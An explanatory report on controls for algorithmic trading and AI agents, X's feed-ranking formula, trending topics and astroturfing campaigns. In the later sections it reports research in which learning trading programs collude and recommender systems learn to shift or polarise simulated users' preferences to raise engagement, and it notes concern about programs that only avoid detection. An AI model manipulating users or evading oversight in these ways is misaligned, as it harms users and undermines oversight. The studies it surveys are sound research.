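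According to the SEC's guide for small firms, *Rule 15c3-5*, the rule would effectively end "naked" access, in which a customer's orders went to the exchange without passing through the broker's checks.

Firms' trading limits can still be inadequate. *Market Access Rule*, a review by FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, lists failings its examiners have found. Some firms set thresholds that were unreasonable for their business or exempted aggressively priced orders from price checks. Others had no adequate procedure for restoring a limit after a temporary increase, or relied on an outside supplier's controls without understanding how they worked.

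European regulators found similar problems when they reviewed these controls in 2024, two years after Citigroup's mistaken order set off the Nordic crash. Most firms had the required limits, but their practices often differed and were not always robust. ESMA responded with non-binding guidance in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

ESMA distinguishes hard blocks from soft ones. A trader must not be able to override a hard block, even with a colleague's consent, unless risk and compliance staff have helped to review the limit behind it. A soft block is a warning that the trader can dismiss, as the Citigroup trader did with 711 warnings at once. ESMA recommends making dismissal take some effort, such as retyping the order.

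ESMA also expects firms to apply their limits both to the whole order and to the pieces an algorithm splits it into. If an algorithm had split the $189 billion that got past Citigroup's controls into 50,000 equal orders, each would have been under $4 million and passed a $5 million limit. A third check, on the running total of the pieces, is meant to catch a program stuck in a loop, as Knight's was.

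A firm may send an order that its controls have blocked, but RTS 6 allows this only in exceptional circumstances. The risk management team must verify each such order, and a designated person must authorise it.

### Why people rarely approve single orders

A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to press a button after seeing a signal, even without stopping to think. The fastest traders in the London study of speed races could respond in about 29 microseconds, more than 8,000 times as fast. A market maker that needed a person's approval to cancel an outdated offer would lose nearly every race.

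Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, describes how this changed his former job. Before he became an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, he was a trader who competed to react first to economic news such as American employment figures. He would prepare several trades in advance and rush to send the one that best fitted the numbers. He says no sensible person now believes they can reliably make money that way.

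Slower trading leaves time for approval, and ESMA notes that some firms require a trader to authorise orders before they go out. Some of these firms may argue that this exempts them from the rules, because the legal definition of algorithmic trading refers to "limited or no human intervention". ESMA rejects this argument because a program has still chosen the price, quantity or timing. ESMA seems right, since a trader who clicks "yes" on hundreds of orders a day may not be judging any of them.

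### Watching a program trade

While a program is trading, staff must monitor it in real time, and the monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Knight's router traded an average of about 147,000 shares a second, so it would have traded some 735,000 before an alert at the five-second deadline. Only the automatic limits are fast enough to stop an error like that at the start. Staff can deal with problems that build up over minutes, as the Citigroup trader did when the algorithm was spreading its sales over the day.

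ESMA reads RTS 6 as requiring both the trader in charge of a program and an independent risk team to monitor it, though the wording could mean that either is enough. ESMA does not accept the head of a trading desk as independent of the desk's traders, and it considers an IT department too weak to challenge them. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times.

After an alert, staff can stop an algorithm for one security, one market or one client, or withdraw it altogether. ESMA wants firms to write down in advance how they will respond to different situations, including when an algorithm keeps triggering the same block.

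### Kill switches

RTS 6 requires every firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its waiting orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader or desk responsible, so that it can cancel one program's orders and leave the others in place. If the algorithm belongs to an outside supplier, ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

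A kill switch cannot undo completed trades. Knight would still have owned everything it had bought before pressing one. A firm therefore needs a plan for managing the positions it is left with. It must also be able to shut a program down without disrupting the market.

No firm can guarantee by itself that a market will still have buyers when trading programs pause. In the Flash Crash, many market makers' programs paused for sensible reasons and the buyers disappeared. MiFID II is meant to limit this by requiring firms with a market-making strategy to sign an agreement with the exchange and keep quoting prices for a set part of the day. But the duty does not apply in exceptional circumstances, including extreme volatility, so it can lapse when sellers most need buyers.

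### Halts by the exchange

A circuit breaker can stop everyone at once. American stock exchanges have three market-wide thresholds, which they measure from the previous day's close of the S&P 500:

| Fall in the index | If it had closed at 6,000 | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15 minutes |
| 13% | 5,220 | 15 minutes |
| 20% | 4,800 | Rest of the day |

The two shorter halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. The exchanges halted trading four times in March 2020, each time at the 7% threshold. Individual stocks also have price bands based on their average price over the previous five minutes. These bands are meant to prevent trades like the one-cent sales of 2010.

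European exchanges have more discretion. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires each exchange to have its own policies for managing volatility, suspending a member's access and cancelling orders and trades.

People choose the thresholds in advance, and the exchange's computers apply them regardless of why prices are falling. The halt then gives traders time they don't have during a crash. In 15 minutes, they can find out whether a news report is true, check their programs and decide whether to resume trading.

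### Records and responsibility

High-frequency firms in the EU must keep accurate, time-ordered records of every order, including cancelled ones, and give them to the regulator on request. After a crash, such records can show who withdrew their offers, which the main academic study of the Flash Crash could not show.

Firms must also run software that looks for signs of market manipulation. It must be able to replay past trading and produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process is partly manual. The SEC is reviewing the Consolidated Audit Trail, the central US record of orders, according to *Setting the Tone* by the law firm Armstrong Teasdale.

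The firm remains fully responsible even if it bought the software from someone else. A contract can commit the supplier to testing an algorithm or keeping its records, but ESMA stresses that the firm cannot transfer its legal responsibility.

These duties changed little in 2025 and 2026. The newer wording of Article 17 in Better Regulation adds that trading systems must meet the standards in DORA, an EU law on financial firms' computer systems that has applied since January 2025.

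Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Eliminating Equities Trade-Through Rule* (2026) reports a US proposal to drop a separate rule that stops exchanges from trading at prices worse than the best available elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) explains that the proposal would also amend the market access rule, because that rule refers to the trade-through rule. The amendment appears only to update references and would leave the limits on orders unchanged.

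### Whether this is enough for programs that learn

A manager approves a program on the assumption that the same program will trade, but a program that keeps learning changes after approval. ESMA considers it good practice to test a program again after retraining, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm can reduce the problem by switching off learning while the program trades and testing each new version before using it, but the program will then adapt more slowly when the market changes.

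Firms can also use machine learning to look for trading signals and a simpler program to act on them, which Hall understood to be current practice in 2024. ESMA now reports that some firms generate signals with neural networks, reinforcement learning or generative AI, and that a conventional algorithm then turns them into orders, often without human intervention. The conventional algorithm is easier to test and limit, but it will still act on a bad signal if the resulting orders stay within its limits.

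Staff may also be unable to tell when to step in. Hall gives the example of a tiny change in prices that flips a neural network's signal from "buy" to "strong sell". The new signal may be an error, or it may reflect a real pattern that no person can see. Supervisors must override some surprising decisions to provide any protection, but overriding all of them would lose much of the benefit of using the network.

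Hall argues that managers remain responsible for what a complex model does, because they chose it over a simpler one. Managers often rely on a simplified explanation of the model, and it may not always behave as explained, but Hall does not accept this as an excuse. He concludes that such programs need internal stop limits, human oversight and a kill switch. He was describing a future risk, and said he was not seeing it in the market at the time.

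This gives managers a strong reason to be careful and prevents a firm from blaming its software, but it does not help them detect hidden problems. The limits applied before each order only block orders that are too large, too numerous or too far from the market price. In the simulations of collusion, learning programs earned extra profits by placing smaller orders than competing traders would, so these limits would not have stopped them. Programs that herd could also stay within their own firms' limits while together pushing the price down. A circuit breaker might interrupt that fall, but it would not detect collusion.

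Better tests may reveal some of these problems. Hall suggests testing learning programs alongside other learning programs and deliberately searching for conditions in which they behave badly. He also wants tests of whether a program complies with the rules or only avoids detection. The annual stress test in RTS 6 has no such requirement. The EU's AI Act also adds little for now, because AI-based trading is not on its list of high-risk uses, which officials review every year.

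AI agents can take many kinds of action, including some that a person used to approve, so the question of human approval arises again. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion among people from banks, technology companies and universities, whose views are not Bank policy. Members thought that requiring a person to approve actions before they take effect, known as keeping a human in the loop, could become "increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents and use them in markets. One member suggested that errors may become hard to detect, and that firms may then need to monitor the individual parts of a system in real time rather than its outputs.

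Members also worried that agents could act too fast for kill switches and circuit breakers, and some asked whether shutting off a system with a kill switch could impede payments across the financial system. The second worry is more serious for a bank's payment software than for a trading program, which a firm can usually stop without disrupting payments. Some members questioned whether AI poses risks to markets beyond those of ordinary algorithmic trading. Others replied that AI systems do not always respond to the same situation in the same way, which makes them harder to test.

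In *Agents of change*, a June speech, Breeden (2026) said that firms probably cannot count on a person to approve everything an agent does. This has been true of high-frequency trading for years. It is a bigger change for payments, where people have so far mostly used agents for recommendations and completed the purchase themselves. Breeden said trading firms still mainly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She also raised the possibility of new market-wide controls for a crash that faulty AI models had caused. Like today's circuit breakers and kill switches, they would restrict trading or halt it.

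The Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators have begun asking banks about the same controls, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times based on unnamed sources. The regulators want to know what limits banks place on AI agents, how banks monitor and approve what the agents do, and whether people remain involved in key decisions. They are also asking whether banks can audit an agent's decisions afterwards and how they would shut one down. The questions centre on uses such as cybersecurity, not on trading. In mid-October 2026 the regulators were still gathering information and had not yet told banks what to do.

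## How a recommendation system ranks a feed

Trading prices are public, but each user of a social network sees a different feed, so outsiders rely heavily on what companies publish about how they rank posts. X released part of its code in 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and a much fuller version in August 2026. The 2026 system gathers candidate posts, predicts how the user would react to each one, combines the predictions into a score, and then filters and rearranges the results.

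### Gathering candidates

X assembles its "For You" feed when a user opens or refreshes it. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) explains that a component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Two others, Phoenix and SimClusters, look for posts from accounts the user does not follow.

To narrow down millions of posts quickly, Phoenix represents the user and each post as a list of numbers and picks posts whose lists closely match the user's. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, the user's list reflects both a lasting profile and recent activity. A change in what someone clicks on should therefore soon change which posts Phoenix finds.

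The system also removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts containing muted words. It starts with a few thousand candidates, selects the best 50 and shows 35. The other 15 are spares in case later safety checks remove some of the 50.

### Predicting what the user will do

For each candidate post, a second part of Phoenix estimates the chance that this user will like it, reply to it, copy its link, report it and so on. It makes about sixty predictions, a few of which are amounts, such as how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

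This part of Phoenix is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most chatbots. X (2026) adapted it from Grok-1, a language model that the AI company xAI released. The transformer learns from records of how users reacted to earlier posts. If people with similar histories replied to about 3% of similar posts, its estimate of the chance of a reply should be close to 3%.

Phoenix scores each post independently of the other candidates, so X can save the scores. A user who refreshes within three minutes may get a feed drawn from the same scored posts.

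### Turning predictions into a score

The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

*score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …*

These were some of the weights in August 2026:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send in a private message | 5 |
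| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The weights apply to the predicted chance that one user will do something, not to the number of people who have done it. After the release, many people misread them to mean that one report cancels out 468 likes (234 ÷ 0.5), and X's developers added a note to the code to correct this. The chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than the chance of a like, so at average rates the report term is less than half the size of the like term.

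The weight on replies varies. X adds 15 to it, making 20, for some original posts when the user and the author follow each other. Suppose two such friends have posted, one a holiday photo and the other a complaint about parking. With invented predictions, and ignoring all other actions, the scores would be:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score with a reply weight of 5 | Score with a reply weight of 20 |
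|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Parking complaint | 6% | 1% | 2% | 0.14 | 0.44 |

The photo's first score is 0.5 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.17. With the same posts, user and predictions, the complaint overtakes the photo once the reply weight exceeds 8.

Predicted negative reactions can reverse the order again. If the complaint also had a 0.1% chance of being reported, it would lose 0.234 points. With the higher reply weight, its score would drop to about 0.21, and the photo would rank first again.

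### Filtering and mixing

Ranking by score alone could fill a feed with posts from one active account, so X lowers the scores of an author's additional posts. The author's highest-scoring post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5%, the one after that keeps 43.75%, and no post keeps less than 25%.

X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. A stranger's post that scored 0.40 would fall to 0.30 and rank below the holiday photo at 0.32. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that the same reduction applies to replies and reposts from accounts the user follows.

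To help little-known authors, the system can also lift one post to around fifteenth or sixteenth place if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has had fewer than 1,000 views. Another step spaces out very similar posts, which slightly lowers the total score.

The system then applies safety rules to each post and may show it, hide it behind a warning or remove it. The rules are stricter for posts from accounts the user does not follow, so a post that an automated check labels as probable spam may still reach the author's followers but disappear from everyone else's recommendations. Finally, the system adds advertisements and may move ordinary posts to keep advertisements away from unsuitable content.

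### What X has published and what it leaves out

Twitter already used a weighted sum in 2023. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* quotes an early reading of the code in which a reply was worth as much as 27 retweets. Twitter soon replaced the weights, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the new ones as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. The reply weight had fallen to 5 by August 2026, but replies don't necessarily count for less, because the weights now multiply a different model's predictions.

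The 2023 formula apparently did not predict how long a user would pause on a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* welcomed this, because people can't help staring at some things they would never choose to share. X now counts viewing time at 0.004 points per predicted second, so 25 seconds add as much to a post's score as a 20% chance of a like. In October 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, announced models meant to predict viewing time more accurately and find posts that people read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X has not disclosed how much influence the models will have.

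A release in January 2026 showed the new design but not how X valued each action. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X claimed in its documentation to have removed "every single hand-engineered feature". The model still does not decide everything, since the August code shows that people choose the weights, the reduction for strangers' posts and the help for small accounts.

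According to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, the most important omission in August was the trained parameters of the live Phoenix model. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes Keith Coleman, X's head of product, as saying that outsiders can run the ranker themselves. However, they can run it only with small versions of the model and artificial data. They can therefore check how X combines predictions, but not what it predicts for a real user and post.

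Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* makes the same point about political bias. A rule that favoured one party would be visible in the code, but a preference the model had learned from users' behaviour would not. The institute believes X's model has learned to favour right-wing populists because their posts attract so many reactions. The published code is not enough to confirm this or rule it out.

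X also withheld the systems that use Grok, its chatbot's language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. X says publishing them would help spammers, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the systems prevents users from checking some of the decisions that can hide their posts.

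X could publish one version of its code and run another. Musk promised in July to invite outside reviewers to compare the two, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Outside researchers examined the code before the August release, but that is a weaker check than inspecting the running system.

The published weights also go out of date quickly. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick compared successive releases with the help of an AI model and found that the weight on "Not interested" had changed from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by about the start of December, while the weight on a like had risen to 0.708.

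### What ranking by engagement selects

A system that ranks by engagement will favour posts that provoke a reaction. Researchers have to ask users whether they are glad to see those posts, because engagement does not measure that.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's algorithmic feed with a chronological one in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In February 2023, a few weeks before Twitter published its code, they recruited 806 users, who installed a browser extension. For each person, the extension collected about ten tweets from the top of the algorithmic feed and ten that would have topped a chronological feed. The participants then answered questions about the tweets, including what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

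Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%. Participants said the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about that side. They slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they did not prefer the political tweets it chose.

The researchers also re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person had said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but it also tended to remove tweets from the other political side. People may also describe the feed they think they should want rather than the one that would satisfy them.

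Newer evidence from X supports this. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study by Epstein, Bernstein and colleagues, who asked 715 users about their personal values, such as humility or pleasure, and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts into the "For You" feed if they conflicted with a user's values than if they matched them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with posts they disagree with, and to the system treating an angry reply as a sign of interest.

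The X formula makes this explanation plausible. The predicted chance of a reply covers furious replies as well as friendly ones, and the formula has no separate term for whether the user was glad to have seen the post. The "Not interested" option partly makes up for this, but only if people tap it often enough on posts that draw angry replies for the model to predict it.

### Which parties Twitter's algorithm amplified

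The largest study of political amplification used an experiment that Twitter had been running since 2016, when it introduced its algorithmic feed and kept a random 1% of users on a chronological one. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2022) compared that group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a random 4% of users with the algorithmic feed. It covered tweets by politicians in seven countries between April and August 2020.

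They measured how much more likely users with the algorithm were to come across a group's tweets than users without it. An amplification of 0% means the algorithm made no difference, and 100% means it doubled the chance.

| Country | Main party of the centre-left | Main party of the centre-right |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Liberals, 43% | Conservatives, 167% |
| United Kingdom | Labour, 112% | Conservatives, 176% |

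The algorithm increased the reach of all four parties, but the parties on the right gained more. In Britain the Conservatives' reach grew by a factor of 2.76 and Labour's by 2.12, a relative advantage of about 30% for the Conservatives. In Canada the right's advantage was about 87%. The algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries, with Germany the exception. In the United States it also amplified right-leaning news outlets more. The researchers did not find that it amplified the far left or far right more than moderate parties.

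Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the algorithm caused the difference in reach, but it doesn't show why. Conservative politicians may have written tweets that drew more replies, or had followers who reacted more. When the researchers measured politicians individually, party membership did not reliably predict amplification, which is some evidence against a simple rule favouring one party's accounts. Most of the researchers worked for Twitter, and outsiders could not repeat the experiment.

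The two groups were also not completely separate. People with the algorithm retweeted posts it showed them, and those retweets appeared in other people's chronological feeds. The comparison therefore can't show what Twitter would have looked like if nobody had used the algorithm.

X has since replaced the system these results describe. In a later experiment, summarised by Nature Asia, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that X's algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and activists, and fewer from traditional news outlets, than a chronological feed did. They also measured effects on users' political views.

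### Learning from behaviour the system has influenced

A ranking model learns from how people responded to the posts it showed them. Its earlier rankings therefore affect the data it uses to make later ones.

A post's position on the page is enough to start such a loop, because posts lower down get less engagement, as the experiment with an imitation Reddit page showed. Suppose two posts are equally appealing, but the one on top gets 100 likes and the other gets 60. A model that doesn't account for position will score the top post higher and put it on top again, where it will collect more likes.

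Engineers can weaken the loop by correcting for a post's position in the feed, or by showing some posts before there is evidence that they are popular, as X does when it boosts small accounts. Without that boost, a post that nobody has seen might never get the reactions it needs to be shown.

X has also deliberately kept part of the loop. It uses a block or report in ranking only if the post appeared in the user's home feed. This makes it harder for a group to bury a post by sharing its link and reporting it together, but it also means the model learns from blocks and reports only on posts the system had already selected.

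Authors respond to the ranking too. When replies raise a post's score, some authors will end every post with a question. Mick reports that X now labels posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. He also reports that, according to X's description of one label, predicted replies will not count towards the score of a post with that label. He could not confirm that X has turned this rule on, because one of its switches is outside the public code.

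Both kinds of loop can occur even if users' tastes stay the same. A model can keep favouring the same posts because it has little data about others. More worryingly, users' preferences may also change, and changing them may help the system meet its objective.

### The incentive to change what users want

Suppose a varied feed gets five clicks a day from a user. A feed of outrage about one topic gets only four at first, but after ten days the user is absorbed in the topic and clicks seven times a day (the numbers are invented).

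| Feed | Clicks on day 1 | Clicks in days 1–10 | Clicks in days 11–30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 5 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| One topic | 4 | 40 | 140 | 180 |

A system trained to get the most clicks today would show the varied feed, but one trained to get the most clicks over the month would do better with the single topic, because that feed changes the user into someone who clicks more. Reinforcement learning can find this strategy, much as it found ways to keep profits high in simulated markets. The system needs neither an instruction to change anyone's preferences nor a concept of a preference.

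X's published formula is closer to the first kind of system. It adds up predictions about how the user will react to one post, and includes no term for how much the user will click next month. A ranking system like this can still change people's interests, but doing so does not raise its score.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a short-term goal is not always a sufficient safeguard. They gave learning programs a choice between two actions. The first gave a larger immediate reward, and the second increased the reward available at the next step. A program that maximizes only immediate reward should choose the first. But when an outer process repeatedly copied the most successful programs and discarded the rest, programs often learned to choose the second, because the outer process favored that choice even though their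 own training goal did not.

They found a similar effect in a simulated news recommender, where the outer process led to larger changes in the users and their interests. The effect weakened when they kept moving programs between groups of users, so that a program rarely benefited from the changes it had caused.

This result could matter for companies that rank by short-term predictions. Engineers test different versions of a feed and keep the ones that do well. If they judge versions by how much people use the app months later, they may select one that increases use by changing users' interests, without intending to or noticing. Whether this has happened at any company is unknown.

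Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained recommenders for long-run engagement on simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they saw. The recommenders learned to shift those preferences towards ones that were easier to satisfy.

To test a remedy, the same researchers trained a model on past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would change users. They then penalised the recommender when the predicted change departed from a baseline they considered acceptable, such as how the users' interests would have developed without the recommender. The penalty prevented much of the manipulation and still left the system with plenty of engagement. Choosing the baseline is difficult because any feed, including a chronological one, influences what people come to like.

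Evans and Kasirzadeh applied the argument to politics in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023). Their program used Q-learning, as the trading simulations did. It consistently learned to show simulated users polarising posts early on, and then posts that matched the views it had helped to create, because polarised users clicked more reliably. They also concluded that existing ways of building such recommenders did not adequately prevent the problem.

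### How much of this applies to real feeds

In all three studies, the researchers decided how simulated users would respond. Evans and Kasirzadeh's users became more polarised when they saw polarising posts, and then clicked more. The program learned to exploit that rule, but its success is not evidence that real people follow it. The strategy will not work if political posts barely change people's views, or if polarised users soon get bored and leave.

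The simulations do show that an ordinary learning method can find this strategy when it exists. The incentive is therefore a design problem for any company that trains its recommender on long-term engagement, and some companies have come close to doing so. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes a reinforcement-learning recommender that Google tested on live YouTube traffic. The researchers measured its success by how much people watched, so the test could not show whether it had changed what people wanted to watch.

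In the YouTube study, bots that followed recommendations generally ended up with less partisan videos than real users did. This is some evidence that the system does not steadily push people towards extremes. But the bots had no preferences to change, so the study cannot rule out a slower effect on people's preferences.

No public study seems to show that a deployed recommender changed users' preferences because doing so increased later engagement. Showing that a feed changed people's interests would not be enough, since a system that only predicts the next click could do that by accident. A better test would randomly assign users to two recommenders that are identical except that one is trained on immediate reactions and the other on engagement over several months. Researchers would ask both groups about their interests before, during and after the test. Only the companies could run this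 test on a real feed or give outsiders the access to run it.

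## How topics trend on social media

Besides ranking a feed for each user, some social networks list the topics that are suddenly popular. Twitter introduced such a list, called Trends, in 2008, and X still has one. The list can show a topic to people who follow none of the accounts discussing it. Advertisers and political campaigners therefore want their topics on it, and some have paid to make a topic trend artificially.

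### A rise above the normal level

In 2010, some users asked whether Twitter was blocking #wikileaks from its list of trending topics, since the hashtag was missing even though many people seemed to be using it. Twitter said it was not. The list was for topics that people were discussing "more right now than they were previously", and use of #wikileaks was not rising fast enough compared with an average day.

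A very simple version of such a rule would be:

*trend score = posts this hour ÷ normal posts per hour*

With invented numbers, a small local hashtag easily beats a huge one:

| Hashtag | Normal posts per hour | Posts this hour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| #football | 20,000 | 22,000 | 1.1 |
| #bridgeclosed | 50 | 1,500 | 30 |

#football has almost fifteen times as many posts, and even gained more of them (2,000 against 1,450). A real system also needs a minimum number of posts, or a word that went from one post to 40 would beat both.

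The program has to keep updating the normal level, which puts steadily growing topics at a disadvantage. Suppose it compares each day with the average of the previous seven, and posts about a protest grow by 10% every day. The score will stay at about 1.4, although the number of posts grows seventeenfold in a month. Nieman Lab reported an analysis which found that Occupy Wall Street, the American protest movement of 2011, was less likely to trend because it grew steadily in this way. Updating also removes old trends. If #bridgeclosed stayed at 1,500 posts an hour, its normal level would rise to 1,500 and its score would fall to 1.

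X's *Trends Recommendations* describes a longer process. The system picks out phrases from posts, leaves out new accounts with few followers, and counts each phrase over several lengths of time. A statistical formula, which X does not give, turns the counts into a trend score. The system then looks for trends that suit each user's location and interests, giving similarity to the user's interests 50% more weight than the trend score. Finally, machine-learning models put the remaining trends in the order likely to get the most engagement.

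A topic can appear in someone's personalised list of trends mainly because it resembles things they already like. Users can switch to an unpersonalised list for a particular place, and in the EU the box of trends beside the main feed is not personalised.

### Popularity that feeds on itself

Once a topic is on the trending list, more people see it and some of them post about it. Nobody can rerun a real trend to measure this effect, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did something similar with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download the songs.

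Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were randomly divided into eight groups and also saw how often earlier visitors in their own group had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every group.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by how often people who saw no download counts downloaded it. In the eight groups, the best songs by this measure never did very badly, and the worst never did extremely well. Almost any other result was possible, so a middling song could do well in one group and poorly in another. In all eight groups, downloads were also more concentrated on a few songs than among the people who saw no counts.

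The likely explanation is early luck. If a few of the first visitors to one group happen to like a song, later visitors see that it is ahead and are more likely to try it.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid in random order, then in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Success was more unequal and harder to predict the second time. Position alone may explain part of the difference, since people also engaged less with posts lower on the imitation Reddit page.

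A follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether false popularity could become real. The researchers reversed the ranking for 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Trends probably work in a similar way. Knowing that a topic is interesting helps rule out complete failure, but it isn't enough to predict which of many interesting topics will take off. Faking the early numbers can improve a topic's chances but can't guarantee that people will join in. The experiment lacked advertising, news coverage and conversation between participants, and Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in the real world. However, a trend list drops topics that stop growing, whereas a download count never falls.

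### Dividing up the causes

Several causes usually contribute to the same trend:

| Cause | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| News events | A reason for many people to post at once |
| Ordinary users | The posts, and the choice of words or hashtag |
| The ranking program | The comparison with the normal level, and the choice of who sees the trend |
| Platform staff | The program's rules, and decisions to remove or explain a topic |
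| Coordinated accounts | An imitation of a sudden rise |

Changing one cause and leaving the rest alone is a better way to judge its effect than giving each cause a percentage. When a bridge closes and #bridgeclosed trends, the trend required both the closure and the posts, so dividing the credit between them would be a mistake. If the program had ranked topics by total posts, #football would have trended instead, so the program made a difference even though it wrote no posts and its rule did not single out bridges.

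Staff have some direct control over which topics trend. According to X, they monitor trends manually, add explanations to some, and may keep a topic off the list if it breaks X's rules or contains profanity. OpenNet Initiative's *#iranelection Censored?* describes Twitter removing a racist topic as early as November 2009.

### Fake trends in Turkey

Coordinated accounts can make a topic trend without any public interest in it. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019) found that this kind of astroturfing, or faking of grassroots support, happened on a large scale in Turkey. Many accounts posted the same keyword within a few minutes and then quickly deleted their posts. Twitter's program still counted the deleted posts, so the keyword reached the trending list with little visible sign of how it got there.

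Some of the accounts were bots, and others belonged to real people whose passwords the operators had obtained. To check this, the researchers created an account and signed it up for a scheme that promised free followers. Over the next six months, the account posted 563 tweets they had not written. Agencies sold the service openly and promoted keywords ranging from a café's name to political slogans.

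The fake posts consisted of unrelated Turkish words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel", which made them easy to recognise in an archive of 1% of all tweets. Elmas and colleagues found that such posts had promoted 32,895 trends between June 2015 and September 2019, and that about 108,700 accounts took part.

The operators created only 6.6% of the trends in Turkey's top 50, but they aimed for the top of the list. On an average day in the summer of 2019, they created 27% of the top ten trends and 47% of the top five. The daily figure peaked at 68%, four days before the rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election.

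Elmas and colleagues also attribute about 20% of the top ten trends worldwide to these attacks. They found no clear cases among trends in languages other than Turkish, so the figure means that fake Turkish trends often reached the worldwide list, not that a fifth of every country's trends were fake.

The evidence that the fake posts caused the trends is strong. In at least 90.6% of the cases the researchers could time precisely, posts that were soon deleted made up at least half of the discussion before the keyword reached the list. The researchers estimate that about 95% of attempts succeeded, but this may be too high because their method could miss small failed attempts.

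Once a keyword was on the trending list, whether it spread further depended on other users. Only the fake accounts posted about one café, but a slogan for a candidate in the Istanbul election spread after popular users adopted it, and a slogan meaning "Syrians get out" caused a public row. These cases don't show that anyone changed their mind or their vote.

Twitter acknowledged the attacks in July 2019, but they were still going on in February 2021. X's current rule against new accounts with few followers would stop some bots, but probably not the hijacked accounts of real people.

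### Romania's annulled election

On 6 December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's presidential election two days before the second round. Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate, had won the first round on 24 November, and the court had confirmed that result on 2 December. It reversed its decision based on intelligence service notes that Romania's president declassified on 4 December.

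According to *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025), the court found that a campaign had promoted one candidate aggressively by misusing social media algorithms, and that the material lacked the labels Romanian law requires on election advertising. The court also found that the candidate had broken campaign finance rules. He had declared no spending, which contradicted the intelligence notes.

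According to OSW's *Romania* (2024), the notes alleged that a businessman had spent around €1 million promoting Georgescu on TikTok. They also described the involvement of a "state actor" and pointed indirectly to Russia.

TikTok later reported a network of 27,217 accounts that had used a seller of fake engagement to post comments supporting Georgescu and a nationalist party, the Alliance for the Union of Romanians (AUR). Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) dates the attempt to December 2024. If the accounts were active only then, they cannot have affected the November vote, though December may be when TikTok found them. TikTok's report is good evidence of coordination but does not show who paid for it.

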